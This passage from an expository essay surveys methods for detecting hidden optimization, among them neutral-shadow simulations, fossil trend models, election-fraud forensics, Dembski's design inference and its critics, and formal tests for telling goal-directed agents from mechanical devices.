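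Guerrero Montero also tried the method on a change that no authority had ordered, a gradual shift between two equivalent endings of the Spanish past subjunctive. At first the method flagged a significant change in 1958, but this result disappeared after a correction for the smaller number of surviving texts from earlier years, which makes the early frequencies noisier. In simulations with similarly uneven data and no real change, the correction cut the false alarm rate from 16% to 2.5%. These simulations are the main evidence for the method's specificity, since a single real control can't show how often the method raises false alarms.

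### Artificial life and its neutral shadow

Unlike linguists, researchers who use computer simulations can run the same history again without selection. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard used this idea to study artificial life, programs in which digital organisms compete, reproduce and mutate. They paired each run with a "neutral shadow". Whenever an organism in the real run reproduces or dies, a randomly chosen organism in the shadow does the same. The two runs therefore have the same population size, timing of births and deaths, and mutation rate, but in the shadow an organism's genes don't affect whether it reproduces or dies.

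Bedau and Packard then measured how long each genotype lasted and how common it became. Some genotypes also last a long time in the shadow, but only by luck. If genotypes in the real run last much longer than any in the shadow, selection is the likely reason.

This null model is unusually good because the shadow grows and shrinks at the same moments as the real population, whereas a population geneticist has to estimate past bottlenecks from DNA. The shadow also has no selection by construction. Where selection acted in the real run is only partly known, because the programmer wrote the rules and can see that some organisms do better than others, but may not know which genotypes succeeded because of an advantage.

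The shadow also removes every kind of selection at once, including the kind that only weeds out harmful mutants, so a difference between the two runs doesn't show that anything new and useful evolved. And the method works only on a world that we can rerun, which rules out the history of life on Earth.

### Fossil lineages

Palaeontologists have only the single history that the rocks preserve. Gene Hunt compiled measurements of how traits such as size and shape changed within fossil lineages. His course slides, *Evolution in Fossil Lineages*, describe 251 series from 53 lineages, many of them small sea creatures, with 6 to 114 samples per series.

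Hunt fitted three models to each series. In an unbiased random walk, the trait changes in steps that average zero. In directional change, the average step is above or below zero, so the trait tends to move one way. In stasis, the trait fluctuates around a fixed value. Hunt then chose the model that fit best after a penalty for extra parameters. The slides list "There is no null model" as an advantage, because no explanation is accepted by default when the data are poor.

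*The multiple directions of evolutionary change* (2008) found that directional change fit best in only 5% of cases, while random walks and stasis each fit best in about half of the rest. Size was more likely than shape to show a gradual trend. Selection may have affected more than 5% of the traits, because selection that keeps changing direction can produce a random walk. Stasis may also be a sign of selection, since drift over a million years would often have carried a trait further. Each of the three patterns has more than one possible cause.

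Nobody knows the true history of any of these lineages, so researchers have used simulations to check the method. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* describes simulated lineages that the researchers sampled as a fossil collector would. Neighbouring samples, though evenly spaced in the rock, could be less than a thousand years apart where sediment had built up quickly, or more than half a million years apart where there was a gap. This resembles the linguists' grouping problem, except that geological processes determine the groups and the groups' dates are uncertain.

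Measurement error, which on average accounted for 44% of the variation in Hunt's series, makes matters worse. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that with realistic errors the method often can't estimate how variable a lineage's steps were. The estimate may be negative, which is impossible, so researchers have to set it to zero. The fitted model then becomes a steady trend with errors around it, which can make directional change look stronger or weaker than it was.

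### Election fraud

The hidden actor may also be a person trying to avoid detection. One way to rig an election is to stuff ballot boxes with extra votes for the winner. Suppose a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 600 vote, 300 of them for the ruling party. If officials add 200 ballots for that party, turnout rises from 60% to 80%, and the party's share rises from 50% to 62.5%. Stuffing therefore links high turnout to a high vote share for the winner.

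In *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (2012), Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues looked for this link in recent elections from eleven countries. Earlier researchers had checked the digits of vote counts for odd patterns, but Klimek and colleagues noted that nobody had firmly established which digits a fair election should produce.

Their own null model is a simulated fair election. It takes the number of voters in each district from the real data and draws turnout and support for the winner from bell curves fitted to the real results. They then added two kinds of fraud. In "incremental" fraud, officials shift some ballots from non-voters and opponents to the winner. In "extreme" fraud, they report nearly complete turnout with almost every vote for the winner. They tried different amounts of each and kept the combination that best matched the real results.

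| Election | Districts with incremental fraud | Districts with extreme fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Russia 2011 | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia 2012 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda | 49% | 1.1% |
| Switzerland | 0% | 0% |

The estimates for the other countries were also zero or close to it. Unlike the test results for English verbs, these estimates did not depend much on how the data were grouped. Both Russian estimates stayed clearly above zero even when Klimek and colleagues merged the country's results into about 85 large regions.

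There were allegations of fraud in Russia, but no independent count of stuffed ballots to check the 64% against. Klimek and colleagues also had no independent proof that the comparison elections were clean.

The main objection is that ordinary regional differences can look like fraud. If people in villages are both more likely to vote and more likely to support the ruling party than people in cities, a village with no fraud can report 80% turnout and 62.5% support, exactly like the stuffed polling station above. The fair-election model does not treat villages separately. Regional differences do appear in two of the comparison countries. Canada's results form two clusters because French-speaking and English-speaking voters differ, and Finland's are stretched out, apparently because a controversial party drew more people to the polls. The method did not indicate substantial fraud in either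 country, but Klimek and colleagues concede that such differences can affect the estimate of incremental fraud.

The same doubt applies to later uses of the method. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* reports a visible link between turnout and vote share where both were high, but says only that this link "can be associated with ballot stuffing".

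In Russia's 2011 election, about 3,000 districts with more than two million registered voters in total reported nearly complete turnout and every vote for the ruling party. Ordinary differences between regions are very unlikely to explain those results, though Klimek and colleagues are a little too strong in insisting that such differences can't explain extreme fraud, since a small, close-knit community might honestly all vote the same way. The evidence that something was badly wrong in those districts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fraud took place in 64% of all districts.

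## Can optimization be recognised when its goal is unknown?

Researchers who look for selection or fraud usually have some idea of what success looks like. A favoured allele becomes more common, and people who stuff ballot boxes want their candidate to get more votes. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to guess it from the outcome, and can always suppose that an optimizer wanted exactly the state that occurred. Any history can then pass for perfect optimization, and Yudkowsky's measure gives the imaginary optimizer a very high score. If the state can vary continuously, like the resting place of a fallen leaf, its exact value had a probability of zero in advance, so the score is infinite.

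### Twenty heads in a row

Alex Altair, in a draft about measuring optimization, compares this puzzle with an older one about coins. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses, including twenty heads, comes up about once in a million tries. Yet most people would conclude that the coin isn't fair after seeing twenty heads, but not after seeing a jumble of heads and tails.

Altair attributes this to people having other hypotheses in mind. Suppose that before the tosses we give a probability of 0.999 to a fair coin, 0.0001 to a coin that always lands heads, and the rest to other kinds of bias. The odds are about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of giving twenty heads, while the other coin always does. After twenty heads, the odds are therefore about 105 to 1 in favour of the coin that always lands heads.

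If the tosses give a jumble instead, we could imagine a coin that always produces exactly that jumble, which would also predict the result with certainty. But there are 1,048,576 such coins, one for each possible sequence, and without a reason to expect one jumble over another, we have to divide the family's total probability equally among them. If the family gets 0.0001, each coin gets about one ten-billionth. The fair coin is still favoured by about 10,000 to 1, because the imagined coin makes the result about a million times more likely than the fair coin does, but its own starting probability is lower than the family's by the same factor.

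The hypothesis that something steered events to this state predicts the state very well, but the more complicated the state, the lower the prior probability of an optimizer that targets it. The state therefore supports the hypothesis only if it has a much shorter description than a typical state.

Altair also gives a reason to expect real optimizers to have targets with short descriptions. If an optimizer stores its goal inside itself and is part of the world it changes, the stored goal has to be much smaller than a full description of that world. This is a good argument about agents, but it doesn't directly cover natural selection, which has no stored goal.

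### The shortest description

To use Altair's answer, an observer has to measure how briefly a state can be described. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of symbols and then stops. A short program can print a million heads, but for most sequences of a million heads and tails, no program is much shorter than the sequence itself. The first million binary digits of pi look like coin tosses, but a short program can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low even if the observer has never heard of pi.

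Chance rarely produces strings with short descriptions. Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, give the standard limit. If a fair coin produces n tosses, the probability that their complexity is m bits or less is at most

2^(m + 1 − n)

There are fewer than 2^(m + 1) programs of m bits or less, each prints at most one string, and the 2^n possible strings are equally likely.

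Elsberry and Shallit apply this to Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official who decided which party's candidates came first on the ballot. Caputo, a Democrat, put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. If a 10-bit program could print that record, a fair coin would produce a record that simple at most once in about a billion tries.

The 10 bits are an assumption, because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program for a string proves that the string is simple, but a researcher who finds none may have missed it. File-compression software, for example, would miss the short program that generates the digits of pi. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a string of a million symbols but could outweigh the evidence from twenty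 tosses.

Even if we could calculate it, Kolmogorov complexity would not distinguish optimizers from other sources of order. A salt crystal, for example, can be described briefly by specifying a small block of atoms and how often it repeats. Elsberry and Shallit give other natural examples, including mineral growths that people mistake for fossil plants and rings of fungi up to 200 metres across. In their view, such tests detect the output of simple computational processes, which include many physical processes. They point out that Caputo's record could equally describe 41 days in California with a strong earthquake on one of them. The pattern rules out a fair coin in both cases, but it suggests cheating only to someone who knows that the letters stand for a politician's choices.

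An optimized object can also lack a short description. Someone who has the lock can describe the notches on its key as "the shape that opens this", but the notches look random to anyone who hasn't seen the lock. Altair suggests two additional checks for a more definite kind of optimizer: whether the process pursues the same end in other surroundings, and whether it contains sensors and a stored criterion.

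### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random strings, which few people would call organised. The physicist Charles Bennett therefore proposed measuring how much computation an object's history involved, which he calls its logical depth. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) treats the shortest program for an object as its most plausible explanation, and the program's running time as the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

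The exact definition also covers programs slightly longer than the shortest. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Any explanation in which the object arose in fewer than d steps therefore contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

The chemist Leslie Orgel's examples of three kinds of order, which Dembski recounts in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, show how the two measures differ.

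| | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Salt crystal | Low | Low |
| Mixture of random polymers | High | Low |
| DNA that codes for a protein | In between | High |

The crystal is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. The random mixture is also shallow, because the best program for it just contains a list of its parts, and printing a list takes little time. Bennett argues that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history.

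Depth also grows slowly. A flask of sterile nutrient can fill with bacteria overnight if someone adds one bacterium, but otherwise it almost certainly won't. The first bacterium already has nearly all the depth of the later culture, since the growth mostly copies it. Bennett proved more generally that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Depth is therefore evidence of a long computation somewhere in the past.

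Logical depth has some of the same drawbacks as Kolmogorov complexity. Proving that an object is deep takes enormous effort, and nobody can prove that an object is shallow. Evidence of an object's history can also disappear. The sun is billions of years old, but its turbulence soon destroys details such as the positions of old sunspots.

The bigger problem is that a long computation need not have a goal. Bennett's example of growing depth is a row of cells that change colour by a fixed rule, and nothing in it favours one pattern over another. Conversely, a person who turns on every switch on a wall has steered it to a target, but the result is as shallow as a crystal. *Algorithmic Specified Complexity* (2014) raises a different objection, that English text and Mount Rushmore seem full of information although long-running programs may not be the best way to describe them.

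### The design inference

The most sustained attempt to detect an unknown designer comes from the intelligent design movement, which argues that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this conclusion. The mathematician and theologian William Dembski set out the method in *The Design Inference* in 1998. He meant the method to apply to watches, plagiarised essays and rigged ballots as well as organisms, so one can assess it without settling the argument about biology.

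In this method, which Dembski calls the explanatory filter, one considers three explanations in a fixed order. If an event was highly probable, one attributes it to a regularity, such as a law of nature. Otherwise one attributes it to chance, unless it is both very improbable and "specified", meaning that it fits a pattern the observer could have given independently of the event. If it meets both conditions, one attributes it to design.

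Dembski illustrates specification with an archer, whose shot is impressive if it hits a target already on the wall but not if he paints the target around the arrow afterwards. In a 2005 paper, Dembski builds the idea on Ronald Fisher's approach to statistics, in which a researcher decides in advance which results will count against a hypothesis, such as ten heads in ten tosses against the hypothesis that a coin is fair. Dembski also allows patterns that people recognise only after the event, provided they derive the pattern from background knowledge and not from the event itself.

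Dembski proposes an extremely strict probability threshold. He estimates that the universe contains 10⁸⁰ particles, that each can change at most 10⁴⁵ times a second, and that the universe will last no more than 10²⁵ seconds. The product is 10¹⁵⁰, so he regards chance as unable to produce a specified event with a probability below about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ anywhere at any time. In practice he also accepts less extreme cases. The probability that a fair coin would put the Democrats first at least 40 times out of 41 is about 1 in 52 billion, and Dembski concludes that Caputo rigged the ballot order.

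Scientists who study the origin of life use a similar calculation without inferring a designer. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define the functional information of a system as

I = −log₂ F

where F is the fraction of possible configurations that perform a given function at least as well as the one observed. If one RNA strand in a million binds a certain molecule at least as tightly as the strand in question, that strand has about 20 bits. This is Yudkowsky's measure with all configurations weighted equally and a chosen function in place of the optimizer's preferences. Hazen, in *The emergence of patterning in life's origin and evolution*, applies it to living and non-living systems in which selection favours some configurations over others.

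### Montañez's bound

Montañez (2018), in *A Unified Model of Complex Specified Information*, put functional information and several of the design movement's measures into one mathematical form. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x under the null model, and let ν(x) be a score for how special x is. Choose a number r at least as large as the sum of the scores of all possible outcomes. The specified complexity of x, in bits, is

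SC(x) = log₂ [ν(x) ÷ (r × p(x))]

Montañez's theorem is that, if the null model is true, an outcome with b bits or more occurs with a probability of at most 2^−b. Under the null model, the average of ν(x) ÷ (r × p(x)) is the sum of all the scores divided by r, which is at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can't reach 2^b with a probability above 2^−b. An outcome with ten bits or more will therefore occur at most about once in a thousand tries.

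The number r prevents the observer from calling everything special. If, in the example of twenty coin tosses, we give equal scores to "all heads" and "all tails" and zero to everything else, then twenty heads has 19 bits, and a fair coin produces one of those two sequences with probability 2⁻¹⁹. If we instead give all the million or so sequences the same score, every sequence has zero bits. This is essentially Altair's answer, because Montañez makes the specifications share a fixed total, just as Altair makes the hypotheses share a fixed amount of prior probability.

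For functional information, Montañez chooses scores that allow a test against any null distribution. When all N outcomes are equally likely, this version subtracts log₂(1 + ln N) bits from the functional information. In the earlier example of sixteen switches, somebody who wanted the first twelve on scored 12 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. Subtracting about 3.6 bits leaves 8.4.

*Finite-Sample Bounds for Two-Distribution Hypothesis Tests* (Hom, Yik and Montañez, 2023) extends the test to cases where the observer can only estimate how special an outcome is. In one example, two students take a fifty-question exam with five possible answers to each question, and both give the same wrong answers to the same twenty questions. Students normally answer 92% of the questions correctly. Hom and colleagues used ten million random exams to estimate how unusual the match was, and calculated that chance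 would produce such a result at most 3.5% of the time. Most of that figure is an allowance for sampling error. In another example, simulated gophers use the test to recognise traps.

Hom and colleagues warn against "SC-hacking", adjusting the test's settings after seeing the data to make the result look more significant. The bound also fails if the observer invents the scores to suit the outcome, because they can then assign the entire allowed total to whatever happened.

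### Does design need a likelihood?

Fitelson, Stephens and Sober (1999), in *How Not to Detect Design*, object that Dembski's filter leaves out how probable the event would be if somebody had designed it. They think Caputo's case is much simpler than Dembski makes it. We would expect the Democrats to come first nearly every time if Caputo favoured his own party, but that result would be extremely surprising if he drew lots fairly. The comparison favours cheating, without needing a special threshold or theory of specification.

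A low probability alone is not enough to reject a hypothesis. Fitelson and colleagues imagine an urn in which either 10% or 1% of the balls are green, and seven of ten balls drawn are green. The probability of this draw is about nine in a million under the first hypothesis and one in a trillion under the second. A rule that rejects any hypothesis that makes the data sufficiently improbable could reject both, although one of them must be true. Comparing the two hypotheses instead shows that the draw favours the 10% urn by a factor of about 7.5 million.

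The filter also requires the observer to reject every chance explanation, including those nobody has thought of, which Fitelson and colleagues say takes "a kind of omniscience". They add that this makes the filter too strict about inferring design, as well as too lenient. Someone who finds a watch on a heath can reasonably infer a watchmaker without first listing every way chance could have produced it.

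In *Another Way to Detect Design?*, published on the website Metanexus, Dembski replies that comparing likelihoods also depends on specification. He argues that we have to notice a pattern in an event before we can say that design makes it probable, and that we then calculate the probability of everything that fits the pattern instead of the exact outcome. People do often notice a pattern first, but once they have a hypothesis, they can use it to calculate the probability of the exact outcome. If Caputo put the Democrats first 95% of the time, the probability of his exact record is about 1 in 160, compared with 1 in 2.2 trillion for a fair coin.

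Dembski's approach of inferring design by elimination relies on an unstated assumption about what designers tend to make. Without that assumption, there is no reason to think that design explains a strange machine any better than an undiscovered natural process does. The approach is more tempting when nobody knows what the designer would have wanted, because an observer can't easily calculate how probable the machine is if aliens of unknown tastes made it, and elimination seems to avoid that calculation.

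### Disputes over the definitions

Elsberry and Shallit argue that Dembski has no consistent way to calculate the probabilities. One of his examples, adapted from a radio signal in the film *Contact*, is a string of 1,000 binary digits meant to list the prime numbers up to 89. Dembski gives its probability as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹, which assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely. But almost 98% of the digits are 1s. If the source produces 1s that often, the probability is about 3 in 10⁴⁸, well above his threshold of 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. Without knowing more about the source, an observer can't say which figure is right.

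They find the same problem in Dembski's treatment of a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins. The program starts with 28 random characters, repeatedly mutates them and keeps the best matches to a line from *Hamlet*. In one passage Dembski says that the finished line has no complexity, because the program is certain to reach it. Elsewhere he says that it is highly complex, because only one random string in about 10⁴⁰ would match it. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different probabilities, and a test needs to measure the same one every time.

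Dembski's idea of specification is also unclear. Elsberry and Shallit noticed that the string in his book leaves out the prime number 59, so "the primes up to 89" doesn't describe it. The slip is small, but it raises the question of how closely a pattern must fit. Dembski also treats the flagellum, the whip-like tail that some bacteria swim with, as specified because it resembles an outboard motor. He doesn't say which other structures would count as a match, so nobody can calculate how often chance would produce one.

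The defenders have improved on this. *Algorithmic Specified Complexity* replaces the informal notion of a pattern with a calculation:

ASC = −log₂ p(x) − K(x | C)

The score is the improbability of the outcome in bits minus the length of its shortest description, given some background knowledge C. Twenty heads from a fair coin have an improbability of 20 bits, so if "all heads" takes 5 bits to describe, they score 15. A typical mixed sequence of twenty heads and tails is just as improbable but takes about 20 bits to describe, so it scores about zero. The background knowledge can include the lock as well as the key.

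Dembski writes in *A theory of everything re:design detection?* (2024), a reposted article, that explaining how design inferences relate to information theory became increasingly urgent after his early books. The second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023), by Dembski and the computer scientist Winston Ewert, combines small probability with short description.

The new measure answers much of the criticism about arbitrary patterns. It also makes the incomputability of Kolmogorov complexity less serious, because an observer who misses the shortest description will overestimate K and so underestimate the score. A high score is therefore still reliable, as long as p(x) is right. But the measure doesn't help in choosing p(x), which was the harder part of Elsberry and Shallit's complaint.

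### What is left after chance

Astronomers faced a real version of the *Contact* problem in 1967, when Jocelyn Bell detected radio pulses that arrived every 1.337 seconds. No natural source known at the time produced such a signal, and her team half-seriously named it LGM-1, for "little green men". Elsberry and Shallit point out that Dembski's method would have called it designed. The astronomers instead weighed artificial and natural explanations against each other. When they found similar signals from widely separated parts of the sky, both a single intelligent source and many independent ones became implausible, and the signals turned out to come from spinning neutron stars.

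Montañez's bound has the same limitation, since it applies only to the null model the observer states. In the exam example, Hom and colleagues assume that honest students make unrelated mistakes, so two students who learned from the same faulty notes could fail the statistical test without cheating. Hom and colleagues also discuss a set of risk scores for criminal offenders, for which an exact version of the test gives a probability of at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ under a fair distribution. This is strong evidence that the scores differ between racial groups, but it doesn't show that anybody intended the difference.

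Very simple processes can produce outcomes that would be almost impossible under a uniform null model. Elsberry and Shallit describe one that starts with an empty string and, at each step, picks 0 or 1 at random and adds that digit to both ends. After 500 steps, the string is a 1,000-digit palindrome. Only 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of that length is a palindrome, which is rarer than Dembski's threshold of 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. The threshold therefore doesn't prevent false detections if the null model omits the process that produced the outcome.

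Natural selection is the most important such process. *"P Hacking" and natural selection* (2023), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, finds no mathematical errors in Montañez's paper but disputes its implications for biology. A genome with a million letters has about 10⁶⁰²⁰⁶⁰ possible sequences, and a random one would almost certainly not work. The test would rightly reject the idea that an organism's genome was drawn at random, but biologists don't claim that it was.

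The article compares selection to a dishonest researcher who tests a hundred useless drugs at the 5% level and reports only the successes. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one drug will seem to work. Selection also picks out the successes, then repeats this among their descendants, so improvements accumulate.

Montañez answers that anyone who proposes such a process should say how probable it makes the outcome. A calculated probability is "the entry fee" for any explanation based on chance, in a phrase that The Panda's Thumb quotes. This is reasonable in principle, because mentioning natural selection doesn't by itself explain a particular organ. But the article replies that an exact figure would require knowing the organism's entire genetics, development and past environment, and that design advocates dismiss requests for a similar calculation for design. If missing probabilities count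 against evolution, they should also count against an unspecified designer.

Dembski's more ambitious reply is a "law of conservation of information". His *Nature's Missing Law of Information* introduces a 2025 monograph arguing that search processes only redistribute existing information. On this view, evolution finds good designs only because the environment already contains the information that guides it. Dawkins's program fits this description, since he supplied the target line.

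Elsberry and Shallit had criticised an earlier form of this argument. The rule that scores each string in Dawkins's program counts matching letters, and a few dozen characters of code can express it. But treating that rule as a random draw from all possible scoring rules, as Dembski's earlier remarks suggest, gives it about 5.8 × 10⁴⁰ bits, which Elsberry and Shallit call absurd. The argument needs a reason to treat all possible environments as equally likely, the same assumption that caused trouble for strings and genomes. Dembski is right that selection depends on an environment that favours some variants over others, but an environment can do this without anybody having arranged it, as when a cold climate favours thicker fur.

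## Can behaviour alone show that a system pursues a goal?

The disputes over design were mostly about finished objects. An observer may instead have a record of something acting over time, such as a chess program's moves, and want to know whether it was pursuing a goal. We could predict the program's next move by tracing every step of its code, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and will pick a good move. Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whereas the physical stance predicts its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics. In Dennett's view, we are justified in saying that a system has goals when this helps us predict what it does, so we don't have to look inside it.

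The intentional stance helps with some systems more than others. If we say that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" describe its behaviour about equally simply.

### Agents and devices

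Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an "agent" by a goal, from which one can work out the best actions. Each family contains many possible descriptions. The test calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each one, then takes a weighted average over the family. This gives M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then

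probability of an agent = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

The ratio of M_g to M_d is a likelihood ratio. A flexible family of rules does not automatically get the higher likelihood, because its likelihood is an average in which the one rule that fits has only a tiny share of the weight, as with Altair's imagined coins.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. The device rules depend only on what is in the square ahead and which way the triangle last moved. That makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules. When the triangle first meets a situation, the device family gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes up every time it meets that situation, the probability of "up" rises to 2/5, then 1/2, then 4/7.

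The agent family has four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the test computes the quickest routes and counts how many of the triangle's moves follow one. It averages over all possible error rates to allow for an agent's mistakes.

The published likelihoods imply the following odds.

| Path | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Nearly 300 million to 1 |
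| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so getting there at all counts for more as evidence than the wasted steps count against it.

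The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the whole wall-following path. The path looks purposeful at first, as if the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but Orseau and colleagues remark that the behaviour seems to lose its agency once the rule is known. Their test also favours a rule over a goal. The published figures for this path are inconsistent, but even the lower one gives odds of 30 million to 1. The verdict is reasonable, though the test could hardly have reached another, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals it considered.

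For the path that changes direction, the result depends on which agents are on the list. If every agent must keep one goal throughout, the test favours a device by about a trillion to 1. It favours an agent only when the list includes agents that occasionally switch goals. So enormous odds in favour of a device may only mean that the observer has not thought of the right kind of agent.

For the random path, the test gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but neither family predicts the path well. A simple model that gives each move a probability of 1/4 makes the path about 20 times more probable than the device family does. The test also has no separate option for pure chance, so it can only compare two poor explanations with each other.

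### How the priors affect the verdict

Running the test also requires knowing what the system is and which of its inputs and outputs to record. An observer looking for a hidden optimizer may not know any of this.

The conclusion also depends on how common agents are. If only one path in a thousand came from an agent, the direct trip to the magenta balloon would be about as likely to have come from a device as from an agent, even though an agent is 940 times as likely as a device to make that trip.

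Weighting the descriptions within each family is harder. Orseau and colleagues consider letting the device family include every computable rule, with more weight on rules that have shorter programs, much as Kolmogorov complexity would suggest. But one of these programs contains a goal and a planner that works out how to reach it, so it is an agent rewritten as a device. The length of the planner then limits how high the odds in favour of an agent can rise, however long the record is.

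Orseau and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, as planners usually do. But if this penalty counts a device's running time and not an agent's planning time, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose a further penalty on complicated goals. These adjustments are sensible, but the result then depends partly on what the observer considers a reasonable answer.

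### Would it have acted differently?

*Agents and Devices* considers only what a system did. *Discovering Agents* objects that this can mistake luck for purpose. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as something that wanted to stop it. The agent–device test also reveals little about a system that makes a single choice between two options, because any description of so little behaviour is already short.

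*Discovering Agents* asks instead how the system would respond if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. It therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it chooses left.

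An experimenter can change the ice so that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side, and give the mouse time to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It will also start choosing left if the ice stays the same but the cheese is usually on the left. The rock, however, won't change size if someone installs a wider pipe.

Further experiments can distinguish ends from means. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

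*Discovering Agents* proves that a systematic series of experiments like these correctly identifies the decisions in a system and the goals they serve. The proof assumes that agents notice every change and respond as well as possible. A real mouse that didn't notice the new ice would look as indifferent as the rock, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

By this criterion, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But the thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler. Likewise, a program whose behaviour no longer changes after training usually isn't an agent, but the training process is.

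This helps someone looking for a hidden optimizer, because it attributes a simple object's purpose to the process that made it. But testing that process would mean running it again under different conditions, which nobody can do with a machine whose makers are gone.

### Records and experiments

*Discovering Agents* assumes that researchers can run experiments, and leaves detecting agents from observation alone to future work. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show why observation may not be enough, even if the observer already knows that a system is a competent agent and knows its goal.

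In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible. Its success depends partly on patients' blood pressure. An observer has a complete record of how often each treatment works and wants to predict what the system will do if all the patients also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit the record perfectly but give different predictions for the new situation.

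| Situation | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|
| In the record, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second. Because 60% of the patients in the record never had good blood pressure, we can't tell from it which model the system has learned, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

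This is a serious problem for applying the criterion in *Discovering Agents* to a record, because the criterion concerns what the system would do in conditions that may never have occurred. But Bellot and colleagues also derive an exact condition under which a record does rule out some of an agent's choices in a new situation. A record is more likely to meet this condition if the conditions of the new situation were already common.

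Natural variation can partly substitute for an experiment. Suppose a firm has cut its prices every time its customers became more sensitive to price. We would expect this if the firm sets prices to maximise profit. But if its costs fell at the same times, the lower costs could explain the price cuts instead. An experiment would rule out that explanation by holding costs constant.

Beliefs may be harder to infer than goals. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports inferring agents' motivations almost perfectly from their actions in a navigation task, but their belief systems with less than 50% success. It suggests asking agents to explain their decisions, or making them compete and negotiate so that their beliefs affect what they do. Both methods require interaction, which a fixed record doesn't allow.

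### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy here means unpredictability. The method starts with a possible goal, such as getting cheese. For every level of success at that goal, it finds the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. The method then takes whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real one and compares it with random choice:

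score for one choice = average of ln(probability of the action under the goal) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)

Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards it 80% of the time, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random choice gives ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. So would one that always avoided it, because consistent avoidance is no more likely to happen by chance than consistent approach. A mouse that moved at random would score zero.

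The score is the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it measures how fast evidence builds up. After ten choices, the odds favour the goal over random movement by about 7 to 1 for the 80% mouse, and by 1,024 to 1 for the perfect one.

But the score compares behaviour only with random movement, so it doesn't rule out a simple mechanical rule. A clockwork mouse that always turns right scores zero here, because it finds the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would get the maximum score. The measure works best when the surroundings vary enough that simple rules fail.

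MacDermott and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. As the agent's moves became more random, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target area, a perfect agent's score fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Reaching an easy goal is generally weaker evidence of purpose, because more kinds of behaviour reach it by accident.

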